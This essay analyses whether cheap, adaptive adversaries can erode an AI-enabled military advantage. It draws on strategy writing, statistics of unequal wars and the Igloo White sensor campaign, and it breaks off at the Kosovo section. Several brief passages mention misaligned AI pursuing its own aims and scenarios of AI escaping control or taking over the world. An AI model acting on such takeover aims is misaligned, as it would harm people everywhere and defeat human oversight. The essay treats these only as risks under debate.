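# Can Low-Tech, Adaptive Adversaries Defeat an Advantage in AI-Enabled Conflict?

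## The claim of decisive advantage and the case from adaptation

Writers on war and AI risk disagree about how much power a lead in AI could bring. Some hold that a large enough lead would settle any conflict, because a state, a company or an AI system with its own aims could use it to outplan and outbuild every opponent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that countries without equally powerful AI would fare like mice in a war against humans. On this view, countermeasures (tactics and devices that reduce the effect of an enemy's weapon or sensor) would work only if supported by comparable AI.

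Others answer that predictability is dangerous in war and that every innovation prompts a counter-innovation. The political scientist Alex Weisiger, in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), points to Ukraine, where both sides counter drones with targeted jamming and plain netting. This argument assumes a low-tech, adaptive opponent, meaning one that has cheaper or older technology than the leader and quickly changes its tactics and equipment in response to what it faces.

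The two camps often seem to contradict each other when they are discussing different things, because "advantage", "defeat" and "low-tech" each have several meanings. An example that settles the question under one meaning may be irrelevant under another.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest form of the claim is that AI could give one actor a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The title refers to AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. By Bostrom's definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

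Before the term was in use, Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) described an agency that gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then uses its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. The result could be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Domination in this sense must be worldwide and lasting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how foreign governments might react to an American lead, defines the advantage similarly, as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The paper also calls the technical possibility of such an advantage deeply uncertain.

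Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a narrower test. Under it, an actor has the advantage if it can, alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while its own development continues, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. This matters for the argument from adaptation because a leader who passed the test could leave guerrillas in a mountain valley alone for a century, provided that nobody there could build a rival AI. Under Bostrom's 2005 description, the same valley would be a small gap in the leader's control.

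A battlefield advantage is much smaller than a decisive advantage, since an army can have one and still lose the war. The data scientist Robert Grossman (2026) defines one kind, "analytic superiority", as the edge an armed force gets from collecting data, building models and putting them into military systems while preventing the enemy from doing the same.

Winning a war is far from dominating the world. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 won within weeks, but it left Saddam Hussein in office and gained no power over Moscow or Beijing. A war has one opponent and usually a limited aim, whereas a would-be world ruler must prevail over every state, including those that could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Pimpale therefore treats a decisive advantage as incompatible with mutually assured destruction, in which neither side can strike first without suffering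 unacceptable damage in return. The leader would have to find and destroy the other side's weapons, shield itself from them, or kill or intimidate the people who could order their use.

The early Cold War is the nearest precedent. By Pimpale's account, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Senior officers urged a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll, and the opportunity closed once the Soviet Union had built bombers and long-range missiles. Whether the United States held a decisive strategic advantage in those years depends partly on whether the definition includes willingness to use the advantage, as Pimpale's does and Bostrom's does not.

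### Three meanings of defeat

People say that a weaker side "defeated" a stronger one when it made a particular weapon ineffective, when it denied the stronger side its aims without destroying its forces, and when it beat the stronger side outright, so that the latter could no longer fight or had to accept terms. An invented war, in which a large state tries to install a new government in a small neighbouring country, shows how far apart these results can be:

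- The large state sends thousands of camera-guided drones, the neighbour's soldiers hang nets over the roads and set out decoys, and within a month most of the drones hit nothing of value.
- The large state turns to bombers and infantry, takes the capital, finds almost nobody willing to serve the government it appoints, and after six years goes home with the old government back in office.
- The large state's army, factories and cities remain intact, the neighbour never had any means of reaching them, and a second invasion is possible the following year.

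The neighbour made a weapon ineffective and achieved denial. It never came near beating its enemy.

A single opponent who can lastingly deny the leader its aims is enough to refute a claim of world domination, because domination means prevailing over everybody. The opponent doesn't have to defeat the leader outright. But the nets by themselves prove little, because a leader who loses the use of one weapon can turn to another, as the bombers in the example show.

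The historical record is hard to interpret here for two reasons. First, the stronger side may simply have stopped trying. Weisiger notes that the United States did not fail to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for lack of military capacity. This supports the view that force does not automatically produce political results. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's definition, which concerns what an actor's advantages would enable, because a government that decides a war is no longer worth fighting may still have been able to win it. Second, a dictator or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend) might accept consequences that a democracy would not. Pimpale gives the example of a biological weapon that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which no democratic state would consider using but a terrorist group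 might.

The other complication is the leader's aims. An occupier who wants taxes, workers and a functioning government needs the population's cooperation, which people can withhold. An attacker who wants only the land, or only to be rid of competitors, does not need anyone to cooperate, and much of what insurgents have done to stronger armies would not obstruct such an attacker.

An AI advantage could also be very dangerous without leading to domination. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a lesser category, the "major strategic advantage", for technology sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala defines a catastrophe as serious worldwide harm with ten million or more deaths. An AI system could cause that much harm even if its takeover attempt failed.

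### Three kinds of lead

Arguments about an AI leader also tend to run together better technology, greater production and faster learning.

Most people picture a capability lead as a lead in technology, with one side's equipment ahead in years of progress or in performance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail* (2024) uses the 1991 Gulf War as its benchmark, with the coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) also starts from a 30-year lead, in the industrial era, and argues that if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months would give the same advantage. Kokotajlo later added that the original argument contained a big mistake. A lead in technology shrinks through diffusion, as inventions spread to others, including rivals. It can also go unused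 for lack of adoption, when an organisation does not build the technology into its equipment, training and methods. Jake Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) notes that the United States had cavalry units on horseback in the 1940s, some thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete.

Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce billions of drones, and AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. Such a cut would undermine the weaker side's usual advantage, which is low cost. Suppose a $100 net stops a $1,000 drone. The cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent on it, is then 0.1. If the attacker's costs fall tenfold, the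 ratio rises to 1 and the defender loses its cost advantage, even though the net works as well as before. Forethought's essay makes a similar argument about whole economies. If growth itself keeps accelerating, an early lead in output could widen until one country produced more than 99 percent of the world's goods. The essay describes as fairly convincing the objection that laggards could copy the leader's inventions, and it concludes that the leader would probably need a concerted effort to prevent diffusion.

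A lead in learning concerns the adaptation cycle, the time from the appearance of a new weapon or tactic to an effective countermeasure. A weapon that opponents learn to counter in eight weeks remains useful if its successor arrives in six. Of the possible leads, this one most directly threatens the case from adaptation, because that case assumes that the weaker side can change at least about as fast as the stronger. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a side with better AI could also find answers to its opponents' countermeasures faster, even to simple ones such as tunnels and decoys.

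A country can lead in technology without adapting faster or producing more than its opponent. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, warns that American plans take technological superiority for granted, while adversaries might field autonomous systems sooner, revise their countermeasures faster and produce more. Any superiority would then last only for short periods, which would get shorter as a campaign went on. We can therefore learn little about a country that has better technology and also learns faster from cases where a country with better technology lost ground to a faster-learning opponent.

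### What counts as low-tech

"Low-tech" is relative to an opponent. Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's overwhelming advantage in 1991 partly to guided munitions, better sensors, sights that let tank crews see farther at night and in dust storms, and superior reconnaissance. A cheap drone of the 2020s, with a stabilised camera, satellite navigation and a commercial chip that can recognise a vehicle, gives one soldier several of those abilities in a backpack. It would have been advanced equipment in 1991 and counts as low-tech only beside an opponent with stealth aircraft, satellites and far larger computers.

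The leader's advantage is also relative. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. If superintelligence arrived, every existing army would be low-tech by comparison, including the American one.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that the spread of affordable drones and AI has allowed smaller states and armed groups to fight more effectively than their size would suggest. Unlike older weapons, though, this equipment depends on chips that somebody else designs and makes. Most adaptive fighters of recent years could buy those chips on an open market. A leader that controlled the supply, and was willing to forgo the sales, might face opponents with much less to adapt with.

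Truly old equipment, by contrast, is hard to hack. Steckler commanded a US military company with roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and judges that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The equipment's age protected it because most of it had no network connection to attack, but age would not protect it against a better missile.

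Being adaptive is separate from being low-tech. An army with old weapons can also cling to old methods, and a rich army can revise its tactics every week. The defeat of a poorly armed force that did not change its methods therefore does not test the case from adaptation.

### Who holds which view, and what evidence exists

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion by expected outcome. Their "dominance doctrine" holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise all others easily. Aschenbrenner is its plainest advocate, and they also cite Amodei and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. The "extinction doctrine" expects the AI itself to escape control and prevail. Amodei takes this danger seriously too, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that a hostile "country" of AI systems would have "a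 fairly good shot at taking over the world". Steckler doubts that AI could seize power by force, but names the researchers Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Carl Shulman among those who have described how it might. Weisiger doubts that the first state with human-level AI would gain a decisive edge over advanced rivals. This view is close to the "replacement doctrine", which expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order among states. Forethought's essay and *Demonstrating Restraint* take positions between these doctrines, and Amadori and colleagues stress that many experts hedge.

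They can draw on statistics of past wars between unequal sides, histories of particular weapons and their countermeasures, the recent wars in Ukraine, Iran and Gaza, tests and war games, and mathematical models. None of this evidence includes observations of a superintelligent opponent, because there has never been one. John Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (November 2026) that some experts expect superintelligent AI as soon as 2027.

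In every recorded war, people did the planning on both sides, even when software picked targets. Tests can pit people against a machine that outplays them, but only under rules that limit what the machine can do. A modeler can assume a lead of any size, but the model's conclusions then depend on that assumption. The evidence therefore has to be extrapolated from human opponents with leads of a few decades at most to a lead of unknown size. How well it applies depends on why adaptation worked in the past. If the weaker side survived because its enemy's planners learned slowly, it might lose that advantage against a superintelligent opponent. But that opponent would still face mountains, tunnels, scarce materials and the time it takes to build and move things.

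## Statistical studies of wars between unequal sides

Single wars can support nearly any claim about unequal conflict, since the weaker side won in Vietnam and lost in the British conquest of the Zulu kingdom. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by listing every war that meets fixed criteria and counting how often the weaker side won. These counts are the broadest evidence for the argument that adaptive adversaries can defeat a stronger side, though they measure something quite different from a lead in technology.

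### Two centuries of lopsided wars

Statistical studies of wars between unequal sides usually start from a list of 197 wars fought between 1800 and 1998. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) introduced the list, which is drawn mainly from the Correlates of War database of armed conflicts. It measures each side's strength as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. Arreguín-Toft halves the stronger side's product, because powerful states have commitments elsewhere, and includes the war if the result is still at least five times the weaker side's product. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops, so the ratio after halving was roughly 50 to 1.

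Because the rule multiplies two measures of size, a country qualifies as strong if its population and number of soldiers are each only a little over three times its opponent's. Stalemates and unfinished wars are counted as defeats for the strong side, so the nearly 30 percent of wars reported as won by the weak side are those the strong side did not win. Korea, where the armistice line ran close to the old border, is counted as a defeat for the strong side.

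The wars in the appendix show a steep trend when sorted by the year they began. The last column below gives Arreguín-Toft's own figures for how often the two sides fought in contrasting ways, among wars whose strategies historians recorded.

| Wars beginning in | Wars with a known outcome | Strong side did not win | Share | Contrasting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 4 | 13% | 5.9% |
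| 1850–1899 | 78 | 15 | 19% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 15 | 36% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 23 | 52% | 22.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the weak side's successes to a mismatch between the two sides' strategies. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one its will to fight. Conventional attack and conventional defence are both direct. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly against civilians. When both sides take the same approach, nothing offsets the strong side's superiority, and it wins. When the approaches differ, the weak side avoids the strong side's full force, the war drags on, and a government that promised a quick win loses support at home.

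The numbers broadly fit this account. Strong sides won 76 percent of wars in which both sides took the same approach, while weak sides won 63 percent of those in which the two sides took opposite approaches. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average, and opposite-approach wars lasted 4.86 years. The pattern held even for weak sides that got no help from abroad.

But strategy explains little of the trend. If the weak side's chances had stayed at 24 percent in same-approach wars and 63 percent in the others, the spread of contrasting strategies from about 6 to about 22 percent of wars would have raised its overall success rate from 26 to 33 percent. The actual rate rose from 13 to 52 percent. Something else had also changed, since strong sides failed to win 2 of 30 same-approach wars in the first half-century and 12 of 30 in the last.

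The 63 percent also rests on only 22 wars that the appendix lists as opposite-approach. The strong side failed to win 14 of them, so judging three of those outcomes differently would lower the figure to half. The appendix also lists some of the best-known weak-side successes, Algeria (1954–62), Soviet Afghanistan and Vietnam, as same-approach wars, which the theory predicts the strong side will win. Arreguín-Toft's text, however, treats Vietnam as an opposite-approach war.

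Vietnam is hard to label because it was several wars at once. By Arreguín-Toft's account, the United States failed to bomb the North into giving up, won the battles between large regular units, lost its search-and-destroy campaign against the guerrillas, and then seriously damaged them with the Phoenix programme, which targeted their leaders. Each side changed its methods after losing. North Vietnamese units that could not survive American firepower learned to "cling to the belt", staying so close to American troops that artillery and aircraft could not fire without hitting their own side. This required no extra equipment. When campaigns are coded separately, the gap between same-approach and opposite-approach contests is wider than for whole wars, with weak sides winning 23 percent of the former and 78 percent of the latter.

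Strong sides also adapt, sometimes brutally. For decades, Russian columns made little headway against the Murids, Muslim fighters in the forests and mountains of the Caucasus. The Russians eventually cut down thousands of trees, virtually deforesting Chechnya, and by 1859 had brought up heavy guns to shatter the mountain strongholds. Guerrilla war needs a refuge and a population willing to help, and it leaves farms and families in the enemy's hands. In 1900 the Boer commanders narrowly voted to keep fighting the British as guerrillas, and their faith in British civility decided the vote. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British camps. Arreguín-Toft concludes that guerrilla war can bring losses too great to bear when the invader's purpose is to destroy the population.

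### Unequal stakes

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) offers an older explanation, based on what each side stands to lose. In the wars that ended European rule in Indochina, Algeria and Cyprus, the insurgents had no means of invading France or Britain. The war was therefore total for the insurgents but limited for the outside power, which could not mobilise fully, and saw no need to, because its survival was not at stake. The obstacle to sending more troops was political, since defeats in the field did not physically prevent it.

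Mack's figures illustrate Henry Kissinger's 1969 summary, which Mack quotes: "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but by 1954 nearly 200,000 troops could not hold it. The battle of Dien Bien Phu ended the French effort, though it involved only 3 percent of French forces in Indochina. At their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than 0.25 percent of the American population. In Algiers the French army broke the insurgents' network, partly by torture, but France gave up Algeria within four years because the war's costs and methods had turned French opinion against it.

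This is a strategy of pure denial, and it requires an opponent that can withdraw without risking its survival. Mack contrasts it with wars in which both sides' survival is at stake and domestic opposition has much less room to grow.

Arreguín-Toft disputes Mack's inference that the stronger side has less at stake. A strong state can persuade itself that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in 1899, when it reasoned that losing control of southern Africa would endanger the sea route to India and with it the empire. Stakes were also as unequal in 1850 as in 1950, so they cannot by themselves explain why weak sides did so much better in the later period. Mack's account does allow for some change over time, since it relies on nationalism to unite the occupied population and on insurgents who have learned not to fight on the enemy's terms.

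Ten of the 23 weak-side successes in Arreguín-Toft's last period ended with an outside power leaving a territory it had ruled or occupied: France in Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria and Cameroon, Britain in Cyprus, Portugal in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, the United States in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. These withdrawals are the largest single group, though not a majority. The others are civil wars such as Cuba's, regular wars such as Israel's, and stalemates. The common dismissal of weak-side successes, that the strong side merely lost interest and left, therefore applies to many of them but not to many others.

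### Machines against insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, objected that Arreguín-Toft had mixed conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, and that simple cross-tabulations could not separate the effect of strategy from other causes such as terrain or type of government. They compiled a new list of 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, limited to conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in which the rebels fought as guerrillas. They counted a government as winning if it destroyed the insurgency or ended the war without political concessions, and as losing if it gave in to all or nearly all demands. Anything in between counted as a draw.

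Before the First World War, the great powers defeated 81 percent of the insurgencies they faced. Afterwards they defeated only 40 percent. Other states' success rate fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. The insurgencies that states failed to defeat include draws, such as the one in Djibouti, where the government ended a rebellion by giving the rebel leaders two cabinet posts.

Great powers and other states had nearly identical results, which is hard to explain only by a rich outsider's lack of commitment. Many of the other states were fighting on their own soil with their survival at stake, and they did slightly worse.

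Lyall and Wilson attribute armies' poorer results against insurgents to mechanisation. Until the First World War, soldiers bought, requisitioned or looted much of their food and fodder where they fought, so they dealt constantly with local people and learned who held power, who was feuding and who might inform. A mechanised army hauls fuel and spare parts from home, uses many of its soldiers to run and maintain machines, and lives on large guarded bases. With less local contact, it struggles to tell insurgents from bystanders, punishes the wrong people, and pushes the undecided towards the rebels.

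To test this, they divided the number of soldiers in each state's army by its number of armoured vehicles the year before the war, and sorted the armies into four groups. Across 167 insurgencies since 1918, the estimated probability of a government victory was 50 percent lower for the most mechanised group than for the least, after allowing for type of government, national power, terrain, distance and outside help. The 95 percent confidence interval for this reduction ran from 7 to 89 percent, so its direction is much more certain than its size. The result held when they compared only armies within the same decade, which makes it less likely that mechanisation and government defeats merely increased over the same period.

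The helicopter figures are more striking than the vehicle figures but less reliable. States that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 of 32, while states that did not won 41 of 103. Unlike the vehicle count, the helicopter count reflects what governments did after the fighting had started, and they probably send helicopters to wars that are going badly.

Other factors mattered at least as much. A government's estimated chance of winning was 87 percent lower when the insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border, and 59 percent lower when the government was a foreign occupier. Occupation made no detectable difference before 1918, which suggests that the unequal stakes Mack described affected outcomes only after the rise of modern nationalism. Mountainous terrain had no significant effect in any period, although it is popularly thought to help guerrillas survive. Greater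 overall power raised a state's chances before 1918 but had no reliable effect afterwards.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles for 17,000 soldiers, while the 101st Air Assault Division had 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured, for 20,000. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot. The task force built around the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but sent out 169 patrols a day, most of which stayed in their vehicles. The 101st learned more and did better, but the 4th was also responsible for Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive, and it relies on interviews with 25 soldiers and marines and on one researcher's service as a divisional planner.

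If this explanation is right, the stronger side struggled less because of its enemies' countermeasures than because of its own equipment, and it kept struggling because armies did not correct the mistake. Lyall and Wilson found that armies all over the world kept adding vehicles after repeated defeats, including armies of poor countries whose only serious enemies were rebels. They attribute this to industrial habit and a shared idea of what a modern army looks like. A stronger side that noticed the error and fixed it within a year would differ from any in the data, as would one that could identify insurgents without talking to local people.

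### Methods, equipment and a gap of three years

*Military Power* (Biddle, 2006) covers armies fighting each other for territory and leaves out guerrilla war, nuclear war, war at sea and the bombing of civilians. Biddle argues that "force employment", the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its equipment, has mattered more than numbers or technology since 1900.

Biddle argues that by 1914 weapons were so lethal that moving troops in a mass across open ground was suicidal, and that improvements since then have mainly increased the distance at which exposed troops can be killed. By 1918 armies had found an answer, which he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and hide, and move in small independent groups while others fire at the enemy to keep them under cover. Commanders arrange defences in depth and hold back reserves. Better weapons help the enemy less against an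 army that masters all this, because it exposes few targets, while an army that has not mastered it suffers more with every improvement in range and accuracy.

In Biddle's account, the value of technology therefore depends on the opponent's skill, because better weapons do much more damage to clumsy forces than to skilled ones. Analysts who counted equipment overrated the Iraqis of 1991, who were well armed but badly handled, and would have underrated the North Vietnamese of 1965 to 1972, who were poorly armed but well handled. Biddle writes that standard measures of national capability predict military outcomes no better than coin flips. Arreguín-Toft found that the bigger side wins about 70 percent of the time, but he included only wars with a large gap in size. Size may matter a good deal when the gap is enormous and very little when it is ordinary.

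This is the most encouraging statistical argument for a low-tech, adaptive opponent, because dispersal and concealment require little equipment. But they require training and a willingness to let junior leaders act on their own, which many governments dislike. Biddle stresses that many states have never mastered these methods.

How far the argument extends depends on the size of the technological gaps in the data. Scharre reports that Biddle found an average gap of less than three years between opponents' military technology in land wars from 1956 to 1992. Scharre concludes that methods decide wars because rivals usually have similar equipment. Between the world wars, for instance, the leading powers all had aircraft. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States after it put naval aviation under the air force.

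The three-year figure makes Biddle's finding weaker evidence about a very large lead. A factor that hardly varies in a sample cannot explain much of the variation in results, however powerful it is in general. Among professional basketball players, for example, height is a poor guide to who scores most, but a team of people five feet tall would still be badly outmatched. If most opponents in Biddle's wars were within a few years of each other, the finding that skill outweighed equipment applies to small differences in equipment. The sample may include a few wars with wide gaps, and those are the ones worth examining. The Gulf War of 1991, where Aschenbrenner puts the gap at 20 to 30 years, falls within the period.

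Arreguín-Toft's list of wars measures strength by multiplying population by number of soldiers, which is a poor proxy for technology. The list records the Second Opium War, in which Britain and France defeated China, as a war that the strong side failed to win, because it counts China as the strong side. It classes Japan's victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and Israel's in 1967, as wins for the weak side, though neither Japan nor Israel was technologically backward compared with its opponents. Such cases show that a smaller, well-organised army can beat a larger one, but they don't show whether spears or small drones can beat something far more advanced.

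### Wars that never began

All these studies count only wars, which are not a random sample of disputes between strong and weak sides. A government that expects to be crushed often gives in without fighting, so the studies miss cases in which the stronger side won by threat alone. Czechoslovakia gave up its borderlands to Germany in 1938 and its independence in 1939 without a war, and neither event is among the 197 cases. Biddle notes that the threat of an American march on an enemy capital strengthens lesser threats even when no army moves.

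Suppose strong states make 100 demands of much weaker ones. Sixty of the weaker states yield and 40 fight, of whom 12 hold out. Historians would record a weak-side success rate of 30 percent in those 40 wars, close to Arreguín-Toft's figure, but the strong side would have got its way in 88 of the 100 cases.

The thresholds for entering a dataset skew the results in the same direction. Lyall and Wilson's list omits uprisings that the authorities crushed before 1,000 battle deaths had occurred. Lyall and Wilson also acknowledge that they have surely undercounted nineteenth-century insurgencies, especially the most complete defeats, in which the state wiped out both the rebels and their society. Since most of the missing cases are early ones, a full record would show an even greater contrast between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

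Strong states also choose which wars to fight, and a government that goes to war only when it expects to win will have a better record than its strength alone would produce. Yuri Zhukov, of the US National Defense University, notes that a growing literature credits democracies' success in war partly to this selectiveness. In Zhukov's own dataset of almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, democracies were more likely to succeed against insurgents. Lyall and Wilson found no such advantage, and found that more democratic states did somewhat worse after 1945. Zhukov's results depend on how strictly one defines success, which may explain some of the disagreement.

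Nobody can tell from the counts alone which bias is larger. The bias from early surrender probably matters more when one side has a huge advantage, because fewer opponents will choose to fight when the gap is larger and more visible. Those who still fight will tend to have good hiding places, a powerful ally or nothing left to lose.

### Reading the numbers for a lead of decades

The closest match in the statistics to a technological lead of decades is the period before 1914, when industrial states fought many opponents that had no industry. Strong sides failed to win only 19 of the 110 wars before 1900 in Arreguín-Toft's data, and the better-armed side won a few of those 19, including the Second Opium War. Weak sides appear to have done worst when the technological gap was widest.

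That reading may be right, but the data cannot confirm it, because nationalism was also weaker then, fewer insurgents had foreign sponsors, and occupying armies still lived among the people they occupied. The great powers generally had the best weapons, but they won 81 percent of their wars against insurgents, about the same as the 80 percent for other states. If equipment had been the main cause, the great powers would probably have won more often.

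The larger obstacle is how far the results must be extrapolated. A paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold, with "a century of military science occurring every decade". At that pace, as in Kokotajlo's argument, a three-year lead, about the upper limit of Biddle's average gap, would amount to 30 years. None of these studies has enough cases with gaps that large to support an estimate.

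These studies are more useful for checking claims of world domination. A strong side with a 70 percent chance of winning each war, roughly the historical rate, would win ten separate wars in a row about 3 percent of the time. Anyone trying to rule the world would therefore need far better odds than strong states have had, or a way to keep most opponents from fighting. This calculation assumes that the wars are independent, which they might not be. A weapon or method that defeats one army may defeat the next nine for the same reason, and each surrender makes the next more likely. But an effective countermeasure could spread among the remaining opponents just as quickly.

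## Cases in which cheap countermeasures eroded a technological lead

Three American-led campaigns left records detailed enough to trace, step by step, how a weaker side finds the flaw in a better weapon, how long that takes and how much it helps. Counts of wars cannot explain these things. Two of the campaigns were attempts to find and bomb hidden vehicles, in Laos from 1967 to 1972 and in Kosovo in 1999. The third was the effort to protect troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

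### Igloo White

During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam sent troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and rivers through the jungle of southern Laos. By 1966 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had decided that bombing the North was not slowing this traffic. He turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists, who proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the idea, and McNamara started the project without waiting for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to comment on the plan. The part over Laos, code-named Igloo White, was operating by late 1967.

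Operation Igloo White used some 20,000 sensors to track trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Some hung in trees from camouflaged parachutes and picked up engine noise and voices, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibration. Relay aircraft passed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched each signal to a map of the trail. Because the sensors lay in strings, the order and timing of their signals gave a convoy's direction and speed. Analysts could predict where the convoy would be when strike aircraft arrived, sometimes only five minutes later. Nobody at the centre saw the trucks, so crews bombed the stretch of road where analysts predicted they would be. In 1971 an Air Force officer told *Armed Forces Journal* that the enemy used to have darkness and trees to hide in, and "now he has nothing."

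The North Vietnamese learned to recognise when US aircraft were dropping sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Nalty's *The War against Trucks* (2005), an official US Air Force history, cites a North Vietnamese general who believed his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because a plane laying sensors came in less steeply and its load appeared to take longer to reach the ground. Soldiers could then search the area and destroy the sensors, avoid them, or feed them false sounds, perhaps by playing a recording of trucks. They also drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool sensors that detected people by their sweat and urine. The Ho Chi Minh Trail, an enthusiasts' website, includes stories of drivers circling a sensor to fake a convoy, but calls them unverified.

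These tricks are better remembered, but road-building probably mattered more. Even at the height of the bombing, the North Vietnamese built one or two miles of new road a day, much of it under a canopy they thickened with fresh branches and potted plants. The sensors responded only to what passed close to them, so planners had to know a road existed before they could watch it.

The countermeasures to American weapons were equally simple. To clear magnetic mines from a river, the North Vietnamese wrapped chains around logs and floated them ahead of the supplies. They set off mines with long trip-triggers by throwing rocks or dragging tree branches on ropes. In the summer of 1970 American aircrews reported destroying 54 of the 140 small dams and jetties that kept one river deep enough for floating cargo, and by November the North Vietnamese had repaired them all. The AC-130 gunship, the best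 American weapon against trucks, needed darkness for protection, so drivers set out shortly before dusk, after the daytime patrols had left and before the gunships arrived. The North Vietnamese also used more expensive countermeasures, and in the last dry season their surface-to-air missiles drove the gunships from the busiest parts of the trail.

The Air Force also adapted. For the 1970–71 dry season, it grouped its sensors into bands across the valleys where routes converged, to make new bypasses harder to hide, and it reported its best results yet.

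The main dispute is whether those results were real. The Seventh Air Force, which controlled the strikes, reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Analysts at the surveillance centre estimated that about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any one time, so the 1970–71 figure was equivalent to hitting the whole fleet about six times in under seven months.

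Some of those hits could have been on replacements, and mechanics could repair a damaged truck, which aircraft could then hit again. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark found that truck imports roughly matched the number of trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed, and thought the claims a reasonable basis for discussion. Nalty, however, gives imports of fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the pilots' claims by 75 percent. That formula was arbitrary, but it would cut the 1970–71 figure to about 5,000, close to a year's imports. Video from the gunships supports a large discount, since photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy the truck.

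Estimates of how much cargo got through vary even more. Just after the 1970–71 season, the Seventh Air Force calculated that all but 11.7 percent of the supplies entering Laos had been destroyed or used along the way. William Momyer, a former commander of the same force, later estimated that about a quarter reached South Vietnam. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, judged that more than two thirds of what started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought that air power could impede perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's logistics.

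In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South, using tanks that had come down the trail undetected. The commander of the Pacific Air Forces asked how the sensor system, which had been running for more than four years, had missed so many tanks, trucks and guns. C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst on the staff, replied that the sensors had not failed but had covered only the roads the Americans knew about, and that "everyone now recognizes that our estimates were in error."

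Nalty concludes that the campaigns did little more than inconvenience the enemy. They cost slightly over $2 billion to set up and about $200 million a year to run. The sensors had done well in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where the Americans knew which approaches to watch. They therefore failed in Laos partly because the Americans did not know where to put them.

After the invasion, the United States mined North Vietnam's harbours and bombed its railway links and the battlefields. In Nalty's view, these attacks worked better because North Vietnam had committed itself to continuous fighting. Before then, it had coped with losses on the trail by delaying attacks until it had enough supplies. The offensive did not overrun the South, and North Vietnam won the war only in 1975, after American forces had left.

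### Kosovo

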